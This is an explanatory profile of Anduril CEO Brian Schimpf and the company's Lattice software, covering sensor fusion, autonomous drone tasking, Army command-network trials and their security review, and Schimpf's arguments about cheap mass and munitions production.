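# Brian Schimpf on Lattice and Software-Defined Autonomous Warfare

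## Who is Brian Schimpf, and what does Schimpf say about future war?

Brian Schimpf is an engineer and the chief executive of Anduril Industries, an American weapons company that he and four others founded in 2017. Anduril makes drones, missiles, surveillance towers, radio jammers and uncrewed submarines. Lattice, the software platform underlying all of them, combines sensor data into one picture and passes tasks to machines and weapons. Schimpf expects future wars to involve very large numbers of cheap machines that do much of their work without a pilot. For several years he has told Congress, journalists and investors that the United States buys too few such machines and relies too heavily on a small number of expensive ones.

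### From Palantir to Anduril

Schimpf, who was 42 in May 2026, grew up with a mother, father and stepfather who were all engineers. According to the Milken Institute's *Brian Schimpf*, an official biography, he founded and led a research programme on autonomous vehicles at Cornell University. Its teams entered DARPA's Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge, driverless-car contests that the Pentagon research agency ran in the 2000s. He then went straight to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, armed forces and businesses, and stayed about ten years. According to Albergotti's (2025) *Anduril CEO*, an interview for the news site Semafor, his early job there was "forward-deployed engineer", Palantir's term for someone who works inside a customer's organisation and fits the software to it. He later built Foundry, one of the company's main products, and became director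 of engineering.

Some of Schimpf's work at Palantir is still off limits in conversation, but he has described the problem behind it. In *Inside Anduril*, a *Fortune* magazine profile (Garfinkle, 2026), he says the Defense Department struggles to access its own data, connect it and build new tools on top of it, a problem he has worked on "for the better part of 20 years."

Schimpf and two friends from Palantir, Trae Stephens and Matt Grimm, had talked for years about starting a new kind of defence company. Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and sold the business to Facebook, wanted to do the same. Luckey and Stephens spoke by phone in late 2016, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. They took inspiration from Stark Industries, the fictional arms firm in Iron Man, and planned to develop products in-house and sell them off the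 shelf. They launched Anduril in June 2017. The fifth founder was Joseph Chen, and all five were still with the company in April 2026, according to Contrary Research, which publishes studies of private companies.

The other founders say Schimpf was the only candidate for chief executive. Grimm told Schimpf that he, Luckey and Stephens had all agreed to defer to him. Stephens reasoned that good engineers want to work for a brilliant one. Schimpf took some persuading, but he has run the company ever since, with Grimm as chief operating officer. Stephens is executive chairman and a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. Luckey has no such administrative job, but he is the best-known founder and came up with several product ideas.

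Luckey's long support for Donald Trump has given Anduril a Republican reputation, but Schimpf calls himself a "minority-opinion Democrat" and, according to Luckey, raised money for Joe Biden. In Washington, Schimpf mostly meets with Democrats and Luckey with Republicans. Schimpf talks about Anduril's weapons mostly in terms of deterrence, and imagines future wars that destroy infrastructure and spare people. He acknowledged to Garfinkle that Anduril's products have killed people and will do so again, adding, "I don't ever celebrate it."

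### The Sentry tower

Anduril's first product was Sentry, a solar-powered surveillance tower that uses cameras and a radar to monitor a border for miles around. The tower was Luckey's idea. Schimpf spent months of 2017 in the California desert writing code and assembling the system with a handful of engineers, who lived in a trailer.

The difficult part was computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. In 2017 it was only starting to work, and it needed graphics processors, power-hungry chips normally found in desktop computers. Compact versions for field equipment barely existed, so the team took ordinary desktop processors into the desert and cooled them with liquid so that they could survive the heat. Schimpf described this workaround to David George, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, an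 interview published in 2025.

The team built the prototype in about three months and demonstrated it to the Department of Homeland Security in late September 2017. The demonstration went well, and a pilot project followed at around six months, then full deployment at around two and a half years. The towers were Anduril's first sale, and US Customs and Border Protection now uses them.

Lattice began with the sensors on a tower. A radar can measure an object's distance and speed but gives little information about what it is, while a camera is better at telling a person from a cow but worse at judging distance. *Sensor fusion* combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is, where it is and where it is going. Software that does this for one tower can also do it for many, and then for drones, ships and other companies' radars. Schimpf and his colleagues decided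 to build it once, as a common core, and to put each new product on top of it.

### Four claims about future war

Schimpf argues that sensors and machines will multiply, and that people cannot steer or watch them all by hand. He says software must therefore combine the data and run the machines, while people remain accountable for the use of force.

In January 2025 Schimpf told George that the quantity of sensors and fielded systems was "going to go through the roof". He thinks American forces are organised around the opposite, with too much money in *exquisite systems* and too little in *mass*. In defence jargon, an exquisite system is a very capable, costly weapon that a military buys in small numbers, such as an aircraft carrier, while mass is the number of weapons a force can field and replace. The American military, he said in Axios' *Anduril CEO* (2024), is "addicted to exquisite, very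 high-end, very irreplaceable systems". He would keep some of them and surround them with cheaper machines.

The trouble with the current generation of drones is that even cheap ones need people to operate them. In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, written testimony for a House Armed Services subcommittee in September 2023, Schimpf (2023) said that a manually piloted and monitored drone needs a crew of a dozen. At that ratio, a thousand drones would require twelve thousand people.

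Schimpf uses *autonomous system* to mean a machine that carries out some or all of a task without a person steering each step. In November 2024 he gave Josh Wolfe of the investment firm Lux Capital the example of a combat aircraft, in the firm's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*. Flying one in combat means settling hundreds of questions, such as whether the enemy can detect it, where to point its sensors, and how to get into the best position for a shot. Schimpf called this "a very hard thing for a human pilot to do", and wants to write the skill into software that any number of aircraft can carry. Anduril describes its products as *software-defined*, meaning that their abilities come mainly from software and that an update can change them. It sells Lattice as a tool for *command and control*, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which commanders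 direct forces and learn what happened.

Schimpf told George in January 2025 that "the military commander that employs a weapon is accountable", and he called the idea of an AI that decides who lives and dies "a crazy version that nobody wants to have". Axios had earlier asked him when robots alone would wage wars. He answered "never", because a war is an attempt to make other people give in.

### Schimpf's commercial interest

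Persuasive military arguments are worth a lot of money to Anduril because it usually develops products at its own expense and then looks for a buyer. Traditional contractors often work on cost-plus terms, under which the government covers their costs and adds a profit. Schimpf argues that this leaves them little reason to finish early or cheaply. At Anduril, he told Wolfe, "We don't make any money until it actually works." One example is Roadrunner, a small jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and can destroy an incoming drone, or fly home and land if nobody orders it to attack. Schimpf said Anduril built it with little more to go on than one buyer's word that it would take the first 50. Because the government may not want what Anduril builds, the company also has to convince officials in advance that they need such products.

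The sums have grown quickly. Anduril's revenue was $2.2 billion in 2025, and the company confirmed to Garfinkle a projection of $4.3 billion for 2026. It had more than 8,000 employees in May 2026 and was still far from making a profit. Its valuation, the worth that the price of a share implies, has gone up faster than its sales:

- In June 2025 investors put in $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Mathews (2025), in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*, reported that $1 billion of it came from Founders Fund, Stephens's firm.
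- In May 2026 a $5 billion round doubled the figure to $61 billion. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led it.
- In October 2026 Anduril opened a sale in which current and former employees could sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reported that the company had confirmed the $90 billion valuation.

The latest figure comes from a private sale at a set price, so it is a less precise guide to Anduril's value than a stock-market valuation would be. Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, had reported discussions of a still higher price in July. Even $90 billion is about 21 times the revenue that Anduril projects for 2026. Investors who pay that much are betting on many years of growth, and most of that growth has to come from governments.

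Anduril depends on one government above all. "We have just outrageously concentrated business," Schimpf told staff in February 2026, when an engineer asked about dependence on a few customers. The US Defense Department is among the largest of them, and in March 2026 the Army signed an expanded agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale* (Ramesh, 2026) reports an October Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion for submarine production, along with Anduril's plan to spend $3.7 billion on a factory in Maryland. The factory will make components for Virginia-class submarines, which are crewed, nuclear-powered and among the most exquisite weapons there are. In 2024 Schimpf had told Wolfe, "We're not going to work on super exquisite stuff." Anduril is supplying parts rather than designing the submarine, and Schimpf's testimony did allow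 for some number of such weapons, but the contract shows that the company's business no longer follows his argument at every point.

Luckey, a founder of Anduril, has become a co-director of Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative to develop military capabilities and produce them at scale. He now helps direct work in the field where Anduril sells. In October 2026, when CNBC asked about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, Schimpf replied, "We win based on the merits."

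This background matters when reading Schimpf's statements, which are mostly testimony and interviews. In the most formal of them, his 2023 testimony, he urged the government to innovate by "buying at scale", through competitions that end in production contracts. Anduril would naturally be among the bidders. Investors in Anduril conducted several of the longest interviews. Wolfe told Schimpf that Lux had "a lot of money invested with Anduril", and George thanked him at the end "as your investor". Schimpf also appeared at a summit that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) held for companies in this line of work, though a CNBC anchor interviewed him there. Sourcery's *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf, $1B+ Revenue & Still Doubling*, from a newsletter about venture investing, ends with the host concluding that Anduril may be undervalued.

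The investor interviews are the best record of how Schimpf thinks, because friendly hosts let him speak at length, but they are a poor test of whether he is right. In the conversation with George, he said that between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the defence budget goes to products like Anduril's, and that 2 per cent would put the country in a "wildly different world". George joked that this sounded like a pitch to venture capitalists, and Schimpf played along, but neither worked out the amount. On a budget of nearly $1 trillion, spending would rise from one or two billion dollars a year to about twenty billion.

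Reporters with no stake in the company have asked Schimpf harder questions. When Albergotti raised a run of bad news in December 2025, including drone crashes and undersea vehicle failures, Schimpf attributed the attention to established contractors defending their territory. He said, "They should try to knock us down a peg, and they're gonna fight dirty."

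## How does Lattice let one operator direct many machines?

Lattice reduces the work people must do for each machine. It combines readings from many sensors into a single map, so operators do not have to watch every sensor separately. It also lets an operator give a goal to a machine or a team of machines and leave the details to onboard software.

In his interview with George, Schimpf describes the military's main job as finding the enemy, engaging, and then assessing whether the action worked. Engaging can mean a strike, jamming or a show of force. Finding the enemy takes many sensors, because the enemy hides and lays false trails, and the sensors produce more data than people can read. Even a perfect system that located every ship, aircraft and soldier in the world would be "overwhelming", he says, unless something sorted out which movements mattered.

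In his 2023 testimony, Schimpf compares Lattice to a phone and a laptop that share data and pass tasks to each other. The comparison fits both halves of the system, but unlike most phones and laptops, Lattice may have to work while an enemy jams its connections.

### From sensors to one picture

The process starts inside each Sentry tower, where a computer does the computer vision and sensor fusion, according to Anduril's *Principles*, a guide for outside developers. Anduril calls this processing "at the edge", meaning on or near the sensor rather than on a central server. It saves bandwidth because a short message that a person is walking at a certain spot uses far less of a weak radio link than video does.

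To combine two readings, software first has to determine whether they come from the same object. A mistake here can make one drone appear on the map as two, or two as one. The software then has to estimate the object's position, and the textbook method gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. Suppose a radar puts a drone 1,000 metres away with a typical error of 10 metres, and a camera puts it at 1,060 metres with a typical error of 30. Weighting each reading by one over the square of its error gives the radar a weight of 0.9 and the camera 0.1. The combined estimate is 1,006 metres, with a slightly smaller error than the radar had alone. Anduril's software may well use a more elaborate method.

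The result is a *track*, the continuously updated record of one detected object. Lattice stores tracks as "entities", a term that covers anything significant to an operator. Docs.rs' code reference for the developer software, *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, defines an entity as "a single known object within the Lattice operational environment". Lattice's Entity Manager gathers these records into the shared map on operators' screens, which Anduril's *API Reference* calls the common operational picture.

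On the podcast Software Engineering Daily, Gokul Subramaniam, a senior vice-president of engineering at Anduril, divided the system into nodes and robots. A node is a computer that people use, anything from a laptop to a data centre, with a database that lets an operator rewind to earlier events. A robot is the computer on a drone, submarine or other machine, usually with a compact Nvidia chip. A network called the mesh links them. Computers publish data on the mesh by topic and subscribe to the topics they need, such as a submarine's position or an aircraft's radar readings. The mesh sends the most important data first.

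Subramaniam's engineers cannot assume that a machine will ever be able to reach Washington or any central server. It may reach only neighbouring machines, and jamming can cut those links too. The mesh therefore re-forms from whatever links remain. Anduril also wants a computer that has dropped out to receive its messages when it reconnects, as a phone receives text messages when it is turned back on. Subramaniam said many Defense Department systems do not work that way.

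The drawback is that no single computer has all the data. During jamming, two commanders may see different versions of the common picture, and a track may show where a ship was minutes earlier. Anduril rehearses these conditions in simulations that deliberately degrade the network and run the same code as the real machines. Subramaniam said that any fault seen in the simulator will definitely turn up in the real world, but that the simulator may miss faults that occur there.

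### From a goal to a plan

*Tasking* means giving a machine a goal and leaving it to work out the steps. Schimpf gave George the example of ordering a team of drones to find any ships in an area and report the ships' locations. The drones would plan their own routes, recognise targets and divide the work again if some of them were lost. He contrasted this with the Predator, an American drone "still flown by a guy with a joystick".

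Such an order travels as a structured message, and Anduril's *Tasks overview* sets out the format. The message contains:

- a written description of the task
- a specification, which gives the goal and its parameters
- a version number
- a record of who created the task and who last changed it

A component called Task Manager routes the message to a "taskable agent", which can be a machine, a group, a piece of software or a person. The task starts with the status "sent". As it works, the agent reports progress, errors and which agents are taking part, and everyone on the network can see the latest status. The task ends as either "done OK" or "done not OK", and after that nobody can update it. These reports supply part of what Schimpf calls assessment, but a drone can finish its task without achieving what the commander wanted.

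The format doesn't specify how six surviving drones should search an area that ten had been covering. Autonomy software has to handle that harder problem. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported that Anduril launched a product for it, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, in May 2023 after at least four years of work. Lattice already ran counter-drone defences for US Special Operations Command. According to ExecutiveBiz, the new product added autonomous piloting, threat identification, coordinated manoeuvres by several machines, and management of communications and electronic signatures, the emissions by which an enemy can detect a machine. It covers a mission from planning to the analysis afterwards, under human supervision, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Scaling Lattice Operating Platform For Autonomous Battlespace*.

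Schimpf wanted Lattice to capture pilots' tactics as well as their flying skills, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril’s new tech could allow single operator to control ‘hundreds’* (2023). An operator can leave a search to the machines only if they can handle what they encounter.

### Connecting other companies' equipment

Most of the equipment that American soldiers use comes from companies other than Anduril, so Lattice is of limited use unless that equipment can connect to it. Anduril offers outside programmers a software development kit, which is a set of tools and data formats. Its three basic kinds of data are entities, tasks, and objects (stored files). To connect a drone, its maker translates the drone's data into entities and adds a catalogue of the tasks it can perform, such as visually identifying a target. An operator can then find the drone on the map and send it those tasks.

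Subramaniam likened the idea to USB, which lets a printer work with a computer even if the two manufacturers never spoke. In an early trial called Desert Guardian, Special Operations Command brought makers of radars, cameras and radio detectors to one site and had them connect their products through the mesh. More than ten sensor teams took part, according to Anduril's announcement in ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024). Subramaniam said systems started working together faster than anyone had thought possible, but added, "I wouldn't say everything worked perfectly."

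In 2023 Schimpf told C4ISRNET and other reporters that the government was right to worry about software "too tied to a single vendor", and that adding a new aircraft or boat to Lattice was "very trivial". The technical sources suggest Lattice is less open than that. Developers have to work out their list of task definitions with an Anduril representative, and the mesh runs on a protocol that Anduril built and patented. When the kit came out, Subramaniam said it opened "a very tiny fraction" of Lattice and none of the autonomy software. An army that builds on Lattice could probably replace its drones more easily than Lattice itself.

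### The counter-drone crew

Schimpf cites defence against drones as the most urgent case for automation. When several drones fly at a base, the soldiers there have minutes to respond. He told George that the radar, camera and weapon are often separate systems, so one person watches the radar, another works the camera and a third pulls the trigger, and they lose time coordinating. Drones now threaten every unit and vehicle, so he thinks soldiers everywhere must be able to defend against them, not just specialists in an operations centre.

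Software can take over most of the steps between detection and firing. Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* reports that the system the Army chose in 2025 takes in tracks from radars, cameras and radio-frequency sensors, calculates firing solutions, "recommends or assigns" a weapon and records the outcome. In Schimpf's version, the operator sees which objects are threats and what the options are, then decides whether to engage, and the system carries out the rest. Software that assigns the weapon could leave the person with less to do, perhaps only to confirm or to watch. Subramaniam said Anduril was starting to think about AI this way, with the human moving from "in the loop", where the process waits for a person, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can stop it.

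Anduril brought in OpenAI to work on this problem. In December 2024 the companies said they would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice to defend against drones, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported. Schimpf told George a few weeks later that the companies were looking at how a frightened operator can make the best decision when several drones attack at once.

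Neither OpenAI nor Anduril appears to have published results from their partnership since, and OpenAI has set limits that would make parts of the job difficult. OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), rules out directing autonomous weapons. It also keeps the models in the cloud and off "edge devices", while a counter-drone system on a vehicle has to work when the enemy cuts its connection. The account doesn't mention Anduril, so the partnership may have different terms. In the same month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) described a narrower role in another project. OpenAI's software would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones but would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

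### Trials against drones in the air and under water

In October 2025 the Army announced that Anduril had won its competition for counter-drone fire control (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Lattice became the fire-control platform for IBCS-M, the Army's command system for counter-drone units on the move. Anduril said Lattice would let one operator handle several threats at once. It also reported that in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, Lattice integrated an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours and destroyed four targets in four attempts (DefenseScoop, 2025). That is a very small sample, and a system that hit 70 per cent of the time would still hit all four targets in about a quarter of such trials.

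A larger test, Flytrap 5.0, followed in Lithuania in May 2026. In this live-fire exercise, American and British forces tried out counter-drone equipment against a live opposing force. MeriTalk's *Army, Allies Test 20 Counter-Drone Systems in Flytrap Exercise* (2026) says the exercise evaluated more than 20 systems. Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, an article hostile to the company, says more than 30 sensors and weapons were on one Lattice network and the Army evaluated 12 of them. Some of their makers had never used Lattice before and, by Anduril's account, connected their equipment in hours rather than the usual weeks or months.

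The Army's own statements are more restrained. The Department of War says the exercise evaluated how well IBCS-M connected counter-drone equipment, and that a team collected data with instruments. MeriTalk reports that it was the first use of test standards from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. That makes Flytrap a better test than a company demonstration. Officials have said what the data will be used for but have not published rates for detections, false alarms or kills. A staff sergeant quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Countering drone swarms* said of the soldiers' role, "We are just seeing how they work."

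Anduril has since used the same software under water. At Lanternfish, a demonstration of Australian, British and American technology, a sonar detected uncrewed submarines and passed their tracks to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's sensor system for the sea floor. Seabed Sentry sent the tracks to Lattice, which forwarded them to the US Navy's command system. Seconds later an operator saw the intruder on a screen, without anyone relaying the information by hand. This account comes from an Anduril press release published by Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026).

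The release says the sonar "consistently" found medium and large vehicles, but gives no detection rate. It also says that harbours need protection from swarms of small vehicles, and that these require a different mix of sensors. Lanternfish is decent evidence that Lattice can pass another company's sonar tracks to the Navy, but much weaker evidence that the system can find small vehicles.

### The Army's command network

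The Army is also using Lattice in a much bigger programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to put its sensors, weapons and applications on one network. In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, while Lockheed Martin led a parallel version. Eight weeks later, Anduril's prototype was working in a field test. At Fort Carson in Colorado, soldiers used it to fire 26 live howitzer missions beside crews with the older equipment. Anduril wrote that those crews struggled with delays while the soldiers using its prototype fired "digitally in seconds".

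The Army's security officials took a harsher view of the early prototype. In an internal memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the system, said it should be treated as "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reported its details. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. An enemy who got in might stay unnoticed. The Army had not assessed the security of some applications from outside companies. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess.

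These faults are serious because the system is designed to let any sensor reach any operator, which also lets an intruder reach more of the network.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review was part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the Army told him it had dealt with several of them. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), Luckey said that Lattice already had the missing features and the first prototype had left them out: "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had". That would explain the missing access controls and logs,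 but not the flaws in other companies' applications, which will keep arriving as long as the network stays open to them.

By August 2026 the Army had made security checks routine. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also run assessments alongside the field tests. The Army says the original faults are gone, but no follow-up memo is public.

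In one of the 2025 exercises, the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). The tests grew, and in May 2026 Anduril ran the system on more than 160 field computers and 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack. The next month the Army picked Anduril to lead the programme's common data layer, which moves information between the other parts of the system. Pomerleau (2026), in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, reported that the layer would combine Lattice with Palantir's Foundry, which Schimpf had built years before, and with software from a smaller company called Raft.

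The best independent account is DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), which covers a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 with about 10,000 soldiers and more than 90 technologies. Its reporter spent four days there and spoke to dozens of soldiers. Soldiers in the field generally found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also described overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The article's title is the verdict of the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis.

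Ceder (2026) reported in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* that the Army went ahead on 30 September, awarding Anduril a contract that starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion over five years. The initial funding will pay to deploy the data layer to I Corps, whose units are thousands of miles apart across the Pacific. Connections will often break there, so the deployment should be a much harder test of Lattice's decentralised design than a desert range.

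### How many machines has one person run?

NGC2 mainly tests whether Lattice can move information between people and equipment. There is less evidence that one person can direct a large group of machines. At the launch of Lattice for Mission Autonomy, Schimpf told Breaking Defense and other reporters that there were "no technology limitations" and that an operator could control hundreds of systems.

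The demonstration closest to that claim took place at EDGE23, an Army exercise at Yuma. One soldier planned a mission and commanded "multiple" uncrewed aircraft, which found, identified and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site in support of a helicopter assault. *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (Macey, 2023) follows the company's account and does not specify how many aircraft the soldier commanded.

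Later figures are larger but don't measure how many machines one person directs. In a Navy exercise called IBP 24.1, more than 100 operators in different places used Lattice with 11 types of uncrewed boat, aircraft and submarine, according to Defense Advancement's *Battle Exercise Demonstrations for Simultaneous Command and Control Software*. That is a count of types, so it gives no ratio of machines to people. In November 2024, when the Pentagon chose Lattice to coordinate drones in Replicator, its programme to field thousands of small drones, Anduril said it had connected hundreds of assets at hundreds of locations.

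No public test has measured how many machines one person can direct in realistic conditions. A useful test would add machines while an opponent jammed the network and sent in decoys, and would measure missed targets, false alarms and how often the operator had to step in.

Schimpf's argument about manpower could hold even if one person can direct only a few drones. A thousand drones would need ten people if each could run a hundred, and two hundred if each could run only five. Two hundred is still a tiny fraction of the twelve thousand needed at the crew ratio in his testimony.

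## Will software or weapons hardware decide military advantage?

Saving labour only helps a force that has plenty of machines, so Schimpf's argument for software depends on his argument about production. He wants the United States to build far more weapons and to redesign them far more often. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that can build, replace and improve its weapons fastest. Recent wars support his claims about numbers and speed better than his claims about autonomy.

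### The argument for cheap mass

Put in order, the argument in Schimpf's testimony and interviews runs like this:

1. The United States relies on a small number of exquisite systems that it cannot replace quickly.
2. Crewed and remotely piloted machines need too many people to multiply, a limit that autonomy removes.
3. Software and commercial parts improve much faster than defence programmes do.
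4. The side that tests, corrects and produces fastest will therefore gain the advantage.

In George and Schimpf's 2025 interview, Schimpf said the pace of iteration is probably the biggest factor in a country's success over 20 or 30 years. When tests are expensive, a programme runs few, so each one has to go well. Engineers then prepare for longer, which raises the cost and reduces the number of tests further. A team with cheap tests can fail, fix the fault and test again while its rival is still preparing.

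Cheap tests require cheap weapons, and Schimpf looks to ordinary factories for ways to make them. Anduril makes the body of a low-cost cruise missile with a hot-press process used for acrylic bathtubs, and moulds the fuel tank like a plastic toy. Its radio jammer uses commercial parts from the 5G phone industry. Ten years ago, he said, the same device would have needed custom chips costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Traditional weapons contain parts that take four years to arrive. Much of this argument is about manufacturing and would hold even for a missile with very simple software.

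### Schimpf's figures and the Iran war

Schimpf gave George three figures to show how far behind the United States is. A new missile takes about 12 years from concept to fielding. China runs hundreds of hypersonic weapons tests a year, while the United States runs four. In war games, the American stock of key munitions runs out in about eight days. He named no source for any of these figures.

Schimpf's figure of 12 years is plausible, though it is at the top of the range that James Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons company, gave Congress in September 2023. In the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2024), he speaks of new vehicles arriving every 10 to 12 years, and elsewhere of 6, 8 or 10 years for a new hardware system.

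Taiclet also supported the general point about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He said China had tested rapidly for decades while American programmes stopped and started with their funding. But he gave no count, and any ratio depends on what counts as a test, since a full flight costs far more than a ground trial, so "hundreds against four" is best read as a rough claim about a real gap.

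Schimpf called war games "sort of questionable" when he gave the eight-day figure. The 2026 war with Iran offers a better check because the United States was firing real missiles. In June 2026, Schimpf said the United States had fired roughly 850 Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles in four weeks and had been replacing them at about 90 a year (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’*). At that rate, replacing them would take more than nine years.

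*US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026) reports a matching estimate from Christian Brose, Anduril's president, of eight to ten years of production used in a few weeks. But Garfinkle had quoted Schimpf a month earlier as saying that the military "shot a decade of production in about three days". That fits the later figure only if nearly all the launches came in the first three days, and Brose's estimate suggests they did not.

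Schimpf also told Garfinkle that the war had used up about 30 per cent of the Tomahawk stock. If 850 missiles were 30 per cent, the stock was about 2,800 and would have lasted about three months at the same rate of fire. That is much longer than eight days, although a war with China would probably use missiles faster, and other munitions may be scarcer. The eight-day figure remains unconfirmed, but the worry behind it looks sound, because a few weeks of firing used up weapons that will take years to replace.

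Software cannot replenish a force's missile stocks, but it can help the force waste less. In a summit interview transcribed in a16z's *Securing America's Future* (2024), Schimpf complained that American forces were firing $2 million missiles at $100,000 threats. Software can assign a cheaper interceptor to a cheap drone, but only if the force owns such interceptors. In remarks that Stassis reported, Brose made the same point about attack, saying that a force that has only Tomahawks will use only those.

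Iran's performance is some of the better evidence for the value of cheap weapons in large numbers. Brose said Iran was still fighting, despite enormous damage, because of low-cost drones and other inexpensive systems. Schimpf pointed to the blocked Strait of Hormuz and said cheap drones had made it easier to attack shipping, refineries and data centres. Both men were describing the effect of price and quantity, and neither credited Iran with better autonomy than the United States.

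### A more moderate position than the slogan

Schimpf said at the 2023 hearing that exquisite systems had an important role and that the country should "augment" them with cheaper machines, so his remark that the military is "addicted" to them makes him sound more opposed to them than he is. When the chairman, Mike Gallagher, suggested that he might prefer Anduril's "cooler autonomous systems" to more of Lockheed's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles, Schimpf replied that he was "a huge fan" of the missile and that the country needed more of them. He said that autonomous machines could help find the missile's targets. Brose likewise says that the government should keep buying exquisite weapons.

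In two statements about war, Schimpf did not put software first. When asked about the Replicator drone programme at the hearing, he said that mass, including weapons already in position before a war, would be "the determining quality". In 2026 he told Garfinkle that modern war is "inherently industrial".

Suppose a force has 1,000 missiles and 20 per cent of them hit. Better targeting software that doubles the rate to 40 per cent produces 200 extra hits, as many as another 1,000 missiles would have produced at the old rate. The software might arrive in months, while the missiles would take years. But the hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so software can at most multiply the hits by five in this example, and it adds nothing once the missiles run out. Software could decide a war between forces with similar stocks, but it is much less likely to save a force that runs out first.

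### Altius and the cost of moving fast

Anduril sent Ukraine large numbers of its Altius drone, which can carry a warhead. Altius and other Anduril drones reportedly crashed, missed targets or struggled against Russian jamming, and Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them, according to Garfinkle. Anduril says Ukraine still uses Altius.

Schimpf admitted to Garfinkle that Altius was a poor match for Ukraine's needs. Anduril had designed it to launch from aircraft, which suits American forces that fight far from their bases. Ukraine did better with cheap drones that soldiers could launch from the ground and factories could make in bulk. He said that if a similar war came a year later, he would first send Barracuda, Anduril's long-range missile.

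Schimpf had described this kind of mismatch in 2024. He told Axios that allies face shorter-range, more defensive problems than the United States does, so American equipment does not always suit them and much cheaper systems often would. Altius is therefore a failure for Anduril that partly supports his theory. Its trouble with jamming is harder to reconcile with that theory. A software-defined weapon is supposed to adapt quickly when an enemy changes tactics, and a poor choice of launch method doesn't explain why Altius struggled to do so. The cause may have been the radios or antennas, which a software update cannot always fix, but that would mean the hardware limited how well Altius could adapt.

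Albergotti writes that Anduril defended the drone crashes and other mishaps reported in late 2025 as trial and error, and that Schimpf compared the coverage with the treatment of SpaceX when it challenged established rocket makers. The comparison is fair for failures on a test range, since trial and error depends on frequent testing, but it is weaker for failures in combat. Reuters, which Albergotti quotes, reported a gap between Anduril's claims and its drones' performance, citing more than a dozen people, including former staff, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine. Those sources could be right even though competitors may have welcomed the story.

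Anduril would need to publish the failure rates of successive versions of a drone to show that it is learning from its failures. A falling rate would support Schimpf's theory of iteration, while a flat one would suggest that the company is moving fast without learning much.

Customers share some responsibility for the risk. Schimpf says he asks them whether they want a product as it is or want to wait another year, and almost all take it immediately. Buying cheap weapons in bulk can leave an army with thousands of units that have the same flaw. Richard Jenkins, whose company Saildrone makes uncrewed boats, warned the 2023 hearing about buying in bulk too early. He said his engineers were still learning every day after a million miles at sea, and that a buyer who had ordered five years earlier would have received "the wrong thing".

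### Taiclet's alternative: upgrade existing weapons

Taiclet agreed with Schimpf that software should improve weapons much faster, but he wanted to start with the weapons that the United States already has. For example, he told the House Armed Services Committee that Lockheed had used software and networking to prepare the Patriot air-defence system for more advanced threats, and that Patriot missiles in Ukraine had shot down Russian hypersonic weapons. He expected a "cat and mouse game" as attacking missiles gained new manoeuvres, with upgrades used in the years before new hardware arrived.

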